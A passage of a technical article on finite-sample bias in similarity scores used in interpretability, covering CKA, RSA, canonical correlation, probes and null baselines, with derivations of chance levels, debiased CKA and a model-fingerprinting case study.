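# Finite-sample bias and missing null baselines in interpretability similarity claims

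## Similarity scores and what a null baseline tells us

Two independent tables of Gaussian noise, each with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, have a centered kernel alignment (CKA) of about 0.5. CKA is a score from 0 to 1 that researchers use to judge whether two neural networks, or a network and a brain area, represent the same inputs similarly. Most readers would take a CKA of 0.5 in a paper for moderate agreement, even though unrelated noise can produce it. The noise tables score this high because each input's similarity to itself counts towards the total. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for the score. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) simulates the same situation, holding one noise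 table at 1,024 by 1,024 and varying the number of columns in the other.

Interpretability is the study of how trained networks work internally. Many of its findings are claims of similarity, such as that two models have learned the same representation, that a layer resembles part of the visual cortex, that two tasks rely on the same components, or that a language model's activations encode the grammar of a sentence. The evidence is usually a score, which means little without a null baseline, the value the score takes when the claimed relationship is absent.

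### The representation matrix

When a network processes an input, each of its internal units outputs a number, the unit's activation. The activations of one layer on n inputs form a representation matrix X, with one row per input and one column per unit, so n rows and d columns. A row is the whole layer's response to one photograph or sentence. A column is one unit's responses across the whole set, which is how Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, define the representation of a neuron. (Letters vary between papers: Chun and colleagues write P for the number of inputs and Q for the number of neurons.)

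To compare two layers, an analyst feeds both networks the same n inputs, so that row i of X and row i of Y correspond to the same input. The columns need not correspond or be equal in number. The inputs can also come in matched pairs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, so row i holds an image's activations in one table and its caption's activations in the other. It averages each caption's activations over its tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, to get a single row.

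The analyst partly decides how large n and d are. Convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position of an image, and Raghu and colleagues describe two ways to lay out such a layer. Suppose a layer has 64 filters at 16 by 16 positions, and the analyst uses 1,000 images. Flattening the layer gives 1,000 rows and 16,384 columns. Counting every position as an observation gives 256,000 rows and 64 columns, although the 256 rows from one image are far from independent. This second layout only suits comparisons between versions of the same layer, because positions in different layers do not correspond. The same layer can therefore have n < d or n > d, depending on the layout. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) calls n < d by its usual name, the high-dimensional regime, and notes that the upward bias of the estimator underlying ordinary CKA is worst there.

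Researchers use these tables to study a fairly stable set of questions. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) examines whether networks of the same architecture learn similar representations from different random starting weights, whether layers of different architectures correspond, and how much the training data matter. Raghu and colleagues compared each layer during training with its final state to see which layers settle first. Huh and colleagues studied whether models grow more alike as they become more capable, even across vision and language.

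### What each score treats as the same

**Linear CKA** works on tables from which the analyst has subtracted each column's mean:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

The double bars with subscript F mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Up to a constant, the numerator is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence, and the denominator rescales it so that identical geometries score 1. Equivalently, CKA takes the dot product between the representations of every pair of inputs in each network, then measures how well the two resulting n by n tables agree. CKA treats two representations as the same if one is a rotated, uniformly rescaled copy of the other.

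**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** comes from neuroscience and also compares pairs of inputs. Its basic object, as *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* defines it, is a square matrix D whose entry for inputs i and j is the dissimilarity between the activity patterns they evoke, with zeros on the diagonal. The score is a correlation between the entries above the diagonal in the two matrices, often Spearman's rank correlation:

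$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_S\big(\mathrm{vec}(D^X),\,\mathrm{vec}(D^Y)\big)$$

Two systems are the same under this score if they rank all pairs of inputs by similarity in the same order. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) explains that this appeals to neuroscientists because nobody has to decide which neuron corresponds to which unit. Rotating the activations doesn't change the score with Euclidean distances, but it can with correlation distances. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that RSA with squared Euclidean distances and cosine similarity between the matrices is identical to linear CKA if the analyst centres the distance matrices. Without centring, that version of RSA cannot fall below one third for any arrangement of three points in a plane.

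**Canonical correlation analysis** looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible, then for further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A common summary is the mean over all r pairs:

$$\bar\rho=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i,\qquad \rho_1=\max_{a,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa,\,Yb)$$

Applying an invertible linear transformation to either layer's activations does not change their similarity score under canonical correlation analysis (CCA). SVCCA, a variant by Raghu and colleagues, first discards each layer's low-variance directions, typically keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA.

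CKA and canonical correlation can give very different results. If one column of X grows by a factor of 1,000, the canonical correlations do not change, while CKA mostly compares that one column with Y. Researchers disagree about which behaviour is right. Raghu and colleagues favour ignoring linear transformations, with good reason, because the next layer's weights can undo any invertible one, so the network's output need not change. Kornblith and colleagues answer that training is sensitive to scale, and that networks trained from different starting weights share their large principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. A score that ignores scale does not distinguish a match in those directions from a match in the small ones.

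**Probe accuracy** compares a representation with a set of labels. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that an analyst trains to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from activations. For a classifier tested on m held-out inputs,

$$\mathrm{accuracy}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. Two layers are the same to a probe if the label is equally easy to read from both, whatever else they contain. "Easy" depends on the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation loses no information about its input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task on top of it.

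**Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN)** discards nearly all of the geometry. For each input i, let N(i) be the set of the k other inputs closest to it in a given representation. Then

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Under this measure, two representations are the same if every input has the same k nearest neighbours in both. The distances to those neighbours don't matter, and neither does the arrangement of the other inputs. Huh and colleagues, who use k = 10, chose the measure for this reason, because they doubt that it matters exactly how dissimilar two unrelated things are.

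**The Jaccard index** applies to any two sets A and B, for instance the attention heads that two tasks depend on:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index depends only on membership, so a head responsible for most of a task has the same weight as one that barely made the list. The index is easy to confuse with mKNN. The paper by Huh and colleagues formally defines mKNN as the number of shared neighbours divided by k, but its table of metrics describes it as intersection over union. If two sets of ten neighbours share five members, mKNN gives 0.5 and the Jaccard index gives 5/15, or 0.33.

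### Bias, variance, selection and shared inputs

A similarity score can be misleading for several reasons, which papers tend to conflate, and correcting for one often does not correct for another.

Finite-sample bias is the difference between a score's average value on n inputs and the value it would approach with unlimited inputs. The score of 0.5 for noise is entirely bias. With 1,024 columns in each table, ten times as many rows lower it to about 0.09, and unlimited rows lower it to 0. Repeating the experiment at the same size does not reduce the bias. Fresh noise gives almost exactly 0.5 again, so results from five random seeds would have a tiny error bar and look like a solid finding.

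Sampling variance is how much a score varies between draws of inputs. An unbiased estimator can still vary in this way. Debiased CKA, which uses an unbiased estimate of HSIC, averages about 0 on unrelated data, so some of its scores must be negative. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) examines the variance of such estimates for random networks, trained networks and recordings from monkey brain regions. It argues that a measure that normalises away the scale of the representations, as CKA does, needs more samples for an accurate reading. Error bars describe this variance, so they can be narrow around a biased estimate and still miss the true value.

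When analysts do not know in advance which layer of one model should match which layer of the other, they usually score every pair and report the best. Huh and colleagues do this, following Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to the brain. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs, and even if each score averaged 0 for unrelated models, the highest would average above 0. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes how this selection adds to the bias in individual scores, because wide layers give every pair a positive chance score and deep models provide more pairs to choose from. Debiasing each pair's score therefore removes only part of the inflation. Probing has the same problem whenever a paper reports the best layer.

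Two networks can also be similar for uninteresting reasons. Suppose that half the photographs in a test set show night scenes. Almost any system that receives pixels will place dark pictures near each other, so two such systems will score well on CKA whether the test set has a thousand photographs or a million. The estimate is correct, but we can't conclude from it that the two networks have learned the same thing. Gröger and colleagues cite 2022 work by Cui and colleagues that uses regression to remove the effect of shared input statistics from CKA and RSA.

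*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after a brain-scanning study in which standard methods found emotion-related activity in a dead salmon, makes a similar distinction. It counts variance and missing corrections for multiple comparisons as estimation error, which standard statistical practice deals with. It separates this from cases where the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about, such as when a paper takes a probe's ability to decode a concept as evidence that the network computes it. For these cases, it recommends comparison with explicit alternative hypotheses about the computation.

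### Three nulls and the question each answers

A null baseline comes from breaking something on purpose and computing the score again. What one learns depends on what one breaks.

**Shuffled pairing** tests whether the score depends on which input goes with which. It leaves X alone and puts the rows of Y in random order, so one network's response to a dog may be paired with the other's response to a bridge. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of scores called the permutation null. Shuffling preserves everything internal to each table, including n, d and the way its variance spreads over directions, so the shuffled scores carry the same kind of chance inflation as the real one. This is its advantage over a table of random numbers of the same shape. Murphy and colleagues recommend running both controls because brain recordings have structure that Gaussian noise lacks. *Hidden Activations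 are not Enough I* reports such a check in little space, giving a debiased CKA of at most 0.00054 for shuffled pairs with 25,000 inputs. When a paper reports the best of many layer pairs, each shuffled run has to repeat the search.

The night scenes would pass this test easily, because once the rows are shuffled, dark pictures no longer line up with dark pictures and the score falls. The test would correctly detect a relationship between the two networks, but it wouldn't show where the relationship came from.

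Shuffled labels are the corresponding null baseline for probes. The analyst keeps the activations, randomizes the labels, and retrains the probe to measure how much of its accuracy it could reach without any real property to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of the field, defines the standard summary measure, selectivity, as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one.

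What a random-label baseline tests depends on how the labels are randomised. Shuffling them completely leaves a probe nothing to learn that carries over to held-out data, so its accuracy there falls to about chance. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks set a higher baseline. They give each word in the vocabulary one random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs, so a probe can do well by recognising the word and remembering its label. Accuracy on the real task then has to exceed what memorising words would achieve. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two label controls for a probe that separates "recovering" from "failed" states in a model's written-out reasoning. They address the concern that the probe might merely infer how far along the reasoning a state lies and predict the success rate typical of that position. One control gives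 all states at a position the same random label, and measures what the probe decodes beyond position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's exact success rate, and measures whether the probe can distinguish states that differ only in outcome.

**An untrained network** has the same architecture with randomized weights, and is run on the same inputs and analyzed in the same way. This baseline tests whether training contributes to the result. The inputs and labels are still real, so the baseline includes whatever the architecture and data produce without training. Hewitt and Liang regard baselines of this kind as complementary to control tasks, since a random representation tests what the trained representation adds, while random labels test what the probe adds. In the night-scenes example, two untrained networks would probably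 agree about light and dark nearly as well as two trained ones, so the trained networks' agreement would not support a claim about shared learning.

Full randomization is the crudest null baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists finer ones, including resetting the weights of a single block, rotating a representation at random, and using a checkpoint from partway through training. Several require no more than one pass through the network. In the paper's demonstration on a randomized language model, some correlations disappear after a correction for multiple comparisons, which the paper calls the easy case. Findings are harder to judge when they are far above chance but no higher than the same analysis produces on an untrained network.

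## Why CKA is high for unrelated data, and how debiasing works

CKA adds up squared quantities, so chance errors accumulate instead of canceling. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, two unrelated columns of activations typically have a correlation of about 0.03 or -0.03, and the square of either is about 0.001. Comparing two layers of 4,096 units involves almost 17 million pairs of columns, so these small squares make CKA's numerator large.

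### The chance level for noise

Suppose X is an n × p matrix and Y is an n × q matrix, with every entry drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The analyst subtracts each column's mean as usual.

CKA's numerator has one term for each pair of columns. To get the term for a single pair, multiply the two columns entry by entry, add up the n products and square the sum. The sum averages 0 because the columns are independent, but its square does not. Expanding the square gives n squared products, each with an average of 1, and cross terms between different inputs, which average 0. Subtracting the column means lowers the total from n to n − 1. Gröger and colleagues give the full proof. Over all pq pairs,

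$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2=(n-1)\,pq$$

The denominator compares each table's columns with one another. Each of the p diagonal entries of XᵀX is one column's sum of squares, so it is close to n − 1 and its square is close to (n − 1)². The other p(p − 1) entries come from pairs of unrelated columns, and their squares average n − 1, as before. For normal data the total works out exactly as

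$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F^2=(n-1)\,p\,(n+p)$$

and the same holds for Y with q in place of p. Putting the pieces together,

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{(n-1)\,pq}{\sqrt{(n-1)p(n+p)\cdot(n-1)q(n+q)}}=\sqrt{\frac{pq}{(n+p)(n+q)}}$$

which is d/(n + d) when both layers have width d. The approximation lies in treating the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages. This does little harm in large tables, whose sums barely fluctuate. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 units, the chance level is 4,096/5,096, or 0.80.

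An older formula gives almost the same number. Linear CKA on centred tables is identical to the RV coefficient, which Yves Escoufier introduced in the 1970s to measure the association between two sets of variables. Murphy and colleagues quote an approximation by Smilde and colleagues for the RV coefficient of two random matrices:

$$\mathrm{RV}\approx\frac{pq}{\sqrt{(p^2+(n+1)p)(q^2+(n+1)q)}}$$

Cancelling common factors gives the formula above with n + 1 in place of n. For the same example, the result is 4,096/5,097, which matches the earlier value to three decimal places. The extra 1 comes from not subtracting the column means.

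Real similarity does not remove the bias. Gröger and colleagues analyse two networks whose activations mix a shared random component with private ones, so that the true CKA is some value c below 1. They prove that for a fixed number of inputs, widening both layers drives the measured CKA to 1 whatever c is. Repeating the calculation above for their model gives the values in between:

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx b+(1-b)\,c,\qquad b=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

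With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 units, b is 0.80, so unrelated layers score 0.80 and two layers with a true CKA of 0.25 score about 0.85. The bias compresses the whole scale into the range from 0.80 to 1, so a difference of 0.05 between two reported scores can reflect a true difference of 0.25. It can also reverse a ranking, since two layers of 256 units with a true CKA of 0.5 score about 0.60 on the same inputs, well below the unrelated layers of 4,096 units.

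Statisticians had seen this narrow range of scores long before anyone applied CKA to neural networks. *Tests of independence and Beyond* (Josse and Holmes, 2013), a survey of measures of association between tables, describes a simulation in which Smilde and colleagues gradually increased the correlation between two initially uncorrelated matrices. The RV coefficient rose only from 0.85 to 0.99.

### The exact level for a fixed pair of tables

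Real activations vary more in some directions than in others (they are not isotropic). An exact formula still gives the average CKA over all shuffles of the pairing, and it requires no assumption about how the data arose. Josse and Holmes credit it to a 1995 paper by Kazi-Aoual and colleagues on the RV coefficient. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves it for CKA in a few lines.

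Let K and L be the n by n tables of dot products between the centred activations for n inputs, one table for each network. CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the total by the product of the tables' Frobenius norms. Centring makes every row of K sum to 0, so the off-diagonal entries add up to −tr K, where the trace tr K is the sum of the diagonal entries. The same is true of L.

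Shuffling the inputs of the second network rearranges the rows and columns of L together, so a diagonal entry always lands on the diagonal. Averaged over all shuffles, each diagonal position of L holds tr L / n, and each off-diagonal position holds −tr L / (n(n − 1)). Multiplying by K and summing gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\langle K,L\rangle=\frac{\operatorname{tr}K\,\operatorname{tr}L}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{tr}K\,\operatorname{tr}L}{n(n-1)}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}K\,\operatorname{tr}L}{n-1}$$

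where the angle brackets stand for the sum of entrywise products and π for a random shuffle. A shuffle does not change the denominator of CKA, so this time no approximation is necessary:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(K)\,\mathrm{PR}(L)}}{n-1},\qquad \mathrm{PR}(K)=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}K)^2}{\lVert K\rVert_F^2}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

PR is the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions. The λs are the eigenvalues of K, which are proportional to the variance along each principal direction. If k directions share the variance equally and the rest have none, PR is k.

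The derivation also shows that the bias comes mainly from the diagonal. The first term in the numerator's sum comes from the diagonal and makes up (n − 1)/n of the total, or 99.9% with 1,000 inputs. Each diagonal entry is an input's dot product with itself, which is the squared length of its activation vector. These entries are positive in both networks, so their products are positive even when the shuffle pairs unrelated inputs. In high dimensions, the diagonal entries are also much larger than the others, because independent random vectors are nearly orthogonal. Both tables then look like multiples of the identity matrix, and two such multiples have a CKA of 1.

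For isotropic noise, the trace of K is about (n − 1)p and the squared size of K is about (n − 1)p(n + p), so the participation ratio is about (n − 1)p/(n + p). Substituting this for both tables reduces the exact formula to the one in the previous section, the square root of pq/((n + p)(n + q)). With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 columns, the participation ratio is about 803 instead of 4,096, since 1,000 centred rows can span at most 999 directions. At the other extreme, if each table varies along a single direction, CKA is a squared correlation, and its chance level is 1/(n − 1).

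The variance in a trained network's layer can be concentrated in far fewer directions than the layer's width suggests. If one direction carries half of the variance, the participation ratio is at most 4 regardless of width, and the chance level for two such layers on 1,000 inputs is at most 0.004. If 50 directions share the variance equally, the chance level is about 0.05. The formula d/(n + d) would give 0.80 for either layer if it had 4,096 units, so knowing only n and d is enough to suspect bias but not to estimate it.

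Layers of equal width can also differ in bias. Shi and colleagues point out that the baseline grows with each layer's effective dimension, and they calculate it layer by layer for several families of language models. The layers of a single model usually have the same width, but ordinary CKA can still rise from one layer to the next simply because the variance spreads over more directions. A low participation ratio keeps the bias small, but the score then depends almost entirely on a few directions.

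### The unbiased estimator

The remedy is to stop comparing inputs with themselves. HSIC, the dependence measure in CKA's numerator, is an average over randomly drawn inputs. It takes the product of two inputs' similarity in one network and their similarity in the other, and corrects for the average similarity in each. The ordinary estimate lets the same input occur twice in a product. Song and colleagues derived an estimate that uses only distinct inputs:

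$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i\neq j}K_{ij}L_{ij}+\frac{S\,T}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\sum_{i}k_i\,l_i\right]$$

Here kᵢ and lᵢ are the sums of row i in K and L, excluding the diagonal entry, and S and T are the totals of these row sums. The first term multiplies matching entries of K and L. The other two terms do the centring, with divisors that account for the missing diagonal. This estimate is a U-statistic, meaning that it averages one expression over all choices of distinct inputs. Every term in the average has the correct expected value, so the average does too.

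Many implementations use an equivalent recipe from Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities*, which Murphy and colleagues also write out. Zero the diagonal, then replace each off-diagonal entry by

$$K^{u}_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l\neq i}K_{il}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l\neq j}K_{lj}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{l\neq m}K_{lm}$$

Multiplying two such tables entry by entry, adding up and dividing by n(n − 3) gives the same number as Song and colleagues' formula. Debiased CKA is ordinary CKA with this estimate in all three places:

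$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{deb}}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}_u(L,L)}}$$

Murphy and colleagues trace this version to an update of Kornblith and colleagues' paper on CKA.

For example, suppose networks A and B process the same four inputs, and each input has a dot product of 10 with itself in both networks. In network A, inputs 1 and 2 have a dot product of 1, and so do inputs 3 and 4. In network B, inputs 1 and 3 have a dot product of 1, and so do inputs 2 and 4. All other dot products are 0, so no pair of different inputs is similar in both networks.

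Ordinary CKA barely reflects this. Every row of each table sums to 11, so centring subtracts 11/4, or 2.75, from every entry. After centring, the products of matching entries add up to 279 and each table's squared entries add up to 283, so CKA is 279/283, or 0.986.

The debiased version sets the tens in both tables to 0. No pair of inputs has a nonzero dot product in both networks, so the first term in the brackets is 0. The entries of each table now sum to 4, so the second term is 4 × 4/6, or 2.67. The third term, which is subtracted, is 4, so the bracket comes to −1.33. Dividing by n(n − 3) = 4 gives an HSIC of −0.33. Comparing A with itself changes only the first term, from 0 to 4, so HSIC is 2.67/4, or 0.67, and B gives the same value. Debiased CKA is therefore −0.33/0.67, or −0.5.

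There are only three ways to split four inputs into two pairs, so a random shuffle of B's inputs reproduces A's pairs one time in three.

| Score | B has the same pairs as A | B has different pairs | Average over shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CKA | 1 | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Modified RV coefficient | 1 | 0.945 | 0.963 |
| Debiased CKA | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The modified RV coefficient is an earlier correction by Smilde and colleagues, who traced the problem to the diagonal and deleted it from both tables. It does badly here because the tables were already centred. Centring subtracted 2.75 from every off-diagonal entry in both networks' tables, so the remaining entries are all negative and still match. For isotropic noise of width d, the remaining bias is about d/(n² + d), where n is the number of inputs. This is 0.004 for 1,000 inputs and 4,096 units, which rarely matters, but about 0.2 for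 20 inputs and 100 columns. Uncentred noise leaves no such bias.

This may reconcile two results that Josse and Holmes report. Smilde and colleagues found that the modified RV coefficient was around 0 for unrelated matrices with 20 rows and 100 columns, but Mayer and colleagues later showed that it is biased. Mayer and colleagues proposed replacing each squared correlation r² between columns with 1 − (1 − r²)(n − 1)/(n − 2), a standard adjustment that averages 0 when the columns are unrelated. In their simulations, the adjusted coefficient came closer to the true value than the modified RV coefficient did.

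### Noise tables with 10 to 250,000 columns

In their noise simulation, Murphy and colleagues widened one table from 10 to 250,000 columns in geometric steps and scored each pair of tables with ordinary CKA, debiased CKA and the modified RV coefficient. Ordinary CKA rose steeply with the number of columns, while the other two scores stayed near 0. They preferred debiased CKA for the rest of their work, on brain recordings, because it also works with similarity measures other than the dot product.

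With one table's width fixed at 1,024, the chance-level formula predicts that ordinary CKA rises from about 0.07 when the other table has 10 columns to 0.50 at 1,024 columns and 0.71 at 250,000. It cannot go much higher, because the fixed table's participation ratio is only about half its maximum. Murphy and colleagues write that independent random data can drive ordinary CKA to its maximum value, but that requires both tables to be much wider than they are long.

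Such a sweep also resembles a common research design, in which an analyst with a fixed set of images compares one brain area or reference layer with layers of different widths and reports which matches best. On unrelated data, ordinary CKA would be highest for the widest layer.

### What debiasing does not fix

Debiased CKA is still biased, even though its numerator and the square of each factor in its denominator are unbiased. This is because the expected value of a ratio or square root is generally not the ratio or square root of the expected values. *Centered Kernel Distance* proves that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. Corrections can reduce the bias, but they often increase the variance. The paper's own measure adds and subtracts HSIC terms without dividing, which gives a squared distance that does have an unbiased estimator. The drawback for many readers will be that a distance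 has no fixed upper limit to compare with, whereas a CKA of 1 always means identical geometry.

The remaining bias disappears for unrelated data. Shi and colleagues prove that the average of debiased CKA over all shuffles is exactly 0 for any pair of tables for which the score is defined. As before, this is because a shuffle changes only the numerator. The remaining bias therefore affects estimates of how similar two related networks are, but it does not make unrelated data look similar on average.

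Single scores still scatter around 0, by an amount that depends almost entirely on the number of inputs, n, and not on width. Shi and colleagues show that the average squared score over shuffles is 2/(n(n − 3)), so the standard deviation is about 0.077 with 20 inputs, 0.007 with 200 and 0.0014 with 1,000. The formula also holds in the four-input example, where the squared scores 1, 0.25 and 0.25 average 0.5, which equals 2/(4 × 1).

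Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1, and this scatter includes negative values. A score of −0.003 on 200 inputs is typical for unrelated data. Negative scores should stay in averages over layers or seeds, because replacing them with 0 would bring back a small upward bias. The shape of the scatter depends on the data and can be lopsided when a few directions dominate, so a reliable cutoff for significance requires a permutation test rather than the standard deviation alone.

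Debiased CKA also treats the columns as the complete set of units. That is accurate for a network layer, but if the columns are a small sample of a brain area's neurons, the score tends to be too low.

### How CKA settles as inputs are added

More inputs reduce the bias of ordinary CKA, at a rate that depends on the effective dimension. The table gives chance levels for two isotropic layers and for two layers of any width, each with 50 directions that share all the variance.

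| Inputs | 768 units, isotropic | 4,096 units, isotropic | 50 equal directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.0005 |

The table of dot products grows with the square of the number of inputs, so Ciernik and colleagues (2025) looked at whether a subset of the inputs is enough. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, they found across 64 vision models that 10,000 diverse images are enough to estimate linear CKA accurately for a dataset the size of ImageNet, which has over a million. That would be too few for isotropic layers of a few thousand units. It is probably enough here because image representations concentrate their variance in far fewer directions, as in the last column. This finding applies to these models and images, and a layer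 with a flatter spectrum could need many more inputs.

In the worst case, ordinary CKA keeps some bias even when the sample is much larger than the layer width. With 25,000 inputs, isotropic noise in layers of 1,024 to 2,048 units would score between 0.04 and 0.08. Debiased CKA takes almost no extra compute, so there is little reason to rely on sample size alone.

Adding inputs does not lower CKA's chance level if the layers widen in proportion. *Centered Kernel Distance* notes that the limit of CKA can depend on the order in which the numbers of inputs and neurons go to infinity. For noise, CKA goes to 0 if the number of inputs, n, grows first, and to 1 if the width, d, grows first. If both grow in proportion, CKA stays constant at d/(n + d).

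### Model fingerprinting

The bias matters in practice when people use CKA as evidence in disputes over who made a model. Model fingerprinting tests whether one language model derives from another, for example because someone fine-tuned stolen weights. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined fingerprinting methods that use a high CKA between two models' activations as a sign of common origin. They name REEF, CREF and AttnDiff. REEF uses 200 text inputs, and a score below 0.5 counts as a sign that the models are unrelated.

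For isotropic data, d/(n + d) exceeds 0.5 whenever the layer has more units (d) than there are inputs (n), and language models have thousands of units per layer. Tang and colleagues generated pairs of unrelated Gaussian tables with 200 rows and 8,192 columns. CKA was 0.976, as the formula predicts, and debiased CKA was 0.001. With the uncorrected CKA, any two models with such data would be classed as related under REEF's threshold.

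The effect is smaller in real activations. Tang and colleagues used REEF's settings to compare 14 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models including Llama-3.1-8b, Mistral-7b and several Qwen models. They counted the two versions of the same model as related and every other pair as unrelated.

| Average similarity | Ordinary CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pairs | 0.718 | 0.646 |
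| Related pairs | 0.843 | 0.801 |

The correction lowers the average for unrelated pairs by only 0.07. The earlier relation between measured and true CKA, b + (1 − b)c, holds approximately for any two tables with similar participation ratios and inputs of similar length. We can therefore use these averages to estimate the chance level b, which is roughly 0.2 in both rows. With 200 inputs, this corresponds to a participation ratio of about 40, even though the layers are thousands of units wide. Finite-sample bias was present here, but it was much smaller than the Gaussian experiment suggests and was not the main reason unrelated models looked alike.

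Most of the similarity remained after debiasing. In a separate comparison of the seven models, the debiased scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69. When Tang and colleagues gave the same architectures random weights, the average fell to 0.46, still far above the scatter of about 0.007 that 200 unrelated inputs would produce. They attribute the difference between the two averages to training, and suggest that models trained on similar data and tasks come to represent inputs similarly. The 0.46 must come from something that untrained networks share, such as the architecture or the text inputs.

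Tang and colleagues propose a competing fingerprint, based on how activations change from layer to layer, so they have an interest in finding fault with CKA. But their noise result is easy to confirm from the formula, and their strongest evidence against CKA as a fingerprint does not depend on the bias. Debiased CKA was slightly higher between base Qwen3-1.7b and base Qwen2.5-7b (0.685) than between base Qwen3-1.7b and its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

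## Canonical correlation and SVCCA when dimensions rival the sample size

CKA's chance level is often low in trained networks because a few directions carry most of the variance. Canonical correlation analysis does not weight directions by their variance, so its chance level depends on how many directions the analyst includes relative to the number of inputs, and can reach 1.

### Angles between subspaces

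Raghu and colleagues treat a layer as the subspace spanned by the columns of its representation matrix. After centring, every column sums to 0, so with n inputs these subspaces all lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2025), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, define the canonical correlations as the cosines of the angles between two such subspaces. Each weighted sum of columns is a direction, and uncorrelated sums are perpendicular. A correlation of 1 means the subspaces share a direction.

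Two subspaces must overlap when their dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the space containing them, just as two planes through the centre of a room always share a line. Subspaces of p and q dimensions inside an (n − 1)-dimensional space share at least p + q − (n − 1) dimensions, and each shared dimension gives a correlation of exactly 1. With 1,000 inputs and 600 directions from each layer, at least 201 correlations are perfect, whatever the two networks compute.

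The average follows from the shuffling formula for CKA. Let P be the n by n matrix that projects any vector onto X's subspace, and Q the matching one for Y. Bykhovskaya and Gorin show that the squared canonical correlations are the eigenvalues of PQ, so they add up to the trace of PQ, which is also the sum of the entrywise products of P and Q. The rows of both matrices sum to 0 because of the centring, and their traces are p and q. Averaging over all shuffles of the inputs therefore gives

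$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_i\rho_i^2=\frac{pq}{n-1},\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{1}{\min(p,q)}\sum_i\rho_i^2\right]=\frac{\max(p,q)}{n-1}$$

This holds for any data, as long as neither p nor q exceeds n − 1. The level depends on the dimension of the larger subspace. A 500-dimensional subspace of a 999-dimensional space captures, on average, half the squared length of a vector, so comparing it with a layer of only 10 directions still gives a mean squared correlation of 0.50.

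Kornblith and colleagues show that the mean squared canonical correlation of two layers with equal numbers of directions is their CKA after whitening, which rescales every direction to the same variance. Whitening raises a layer's participation ratio to its number of directions. In a layer with 500 directions, canonical correlation therefore counts them all equally, even if one carries half the variance.

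### The Wachter distribution

The average hides how far the individual correlations spread. For two independent Gaussian tables, Bykhovskaya and Gorin give the limiting distribution of the squared correlations as n, p and q grow in proportion. It is named after Kenneth Wachter. With α = p/(n − 1), β = q/(n − 1), α no larger than β, and α + β below 1, its density is

$$f(x)=\frac{\sqrt{(x-\lambda_-)(\lambda_+-x)}}{2\pi\alpha\,x(1-x)},\qquad \lambda_{\pm}=\left(\sqrt{\beta(1-\alpha)}\pm\sqrt{\alpha(1-\beta)}\right)^2$$

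between λ₋ and λ₊, and 0 elsewhere. The upper edge λ₊ is where the largest squared correlation settles.

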